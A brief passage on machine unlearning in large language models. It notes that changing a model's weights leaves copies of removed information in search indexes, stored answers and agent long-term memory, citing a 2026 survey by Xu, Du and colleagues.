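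Changing a model's weights also doesn't remove copies of the claim stored elsewhere. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists search indexes, stored answers and the long-term memory of AI agents among the places where removed information can survive.
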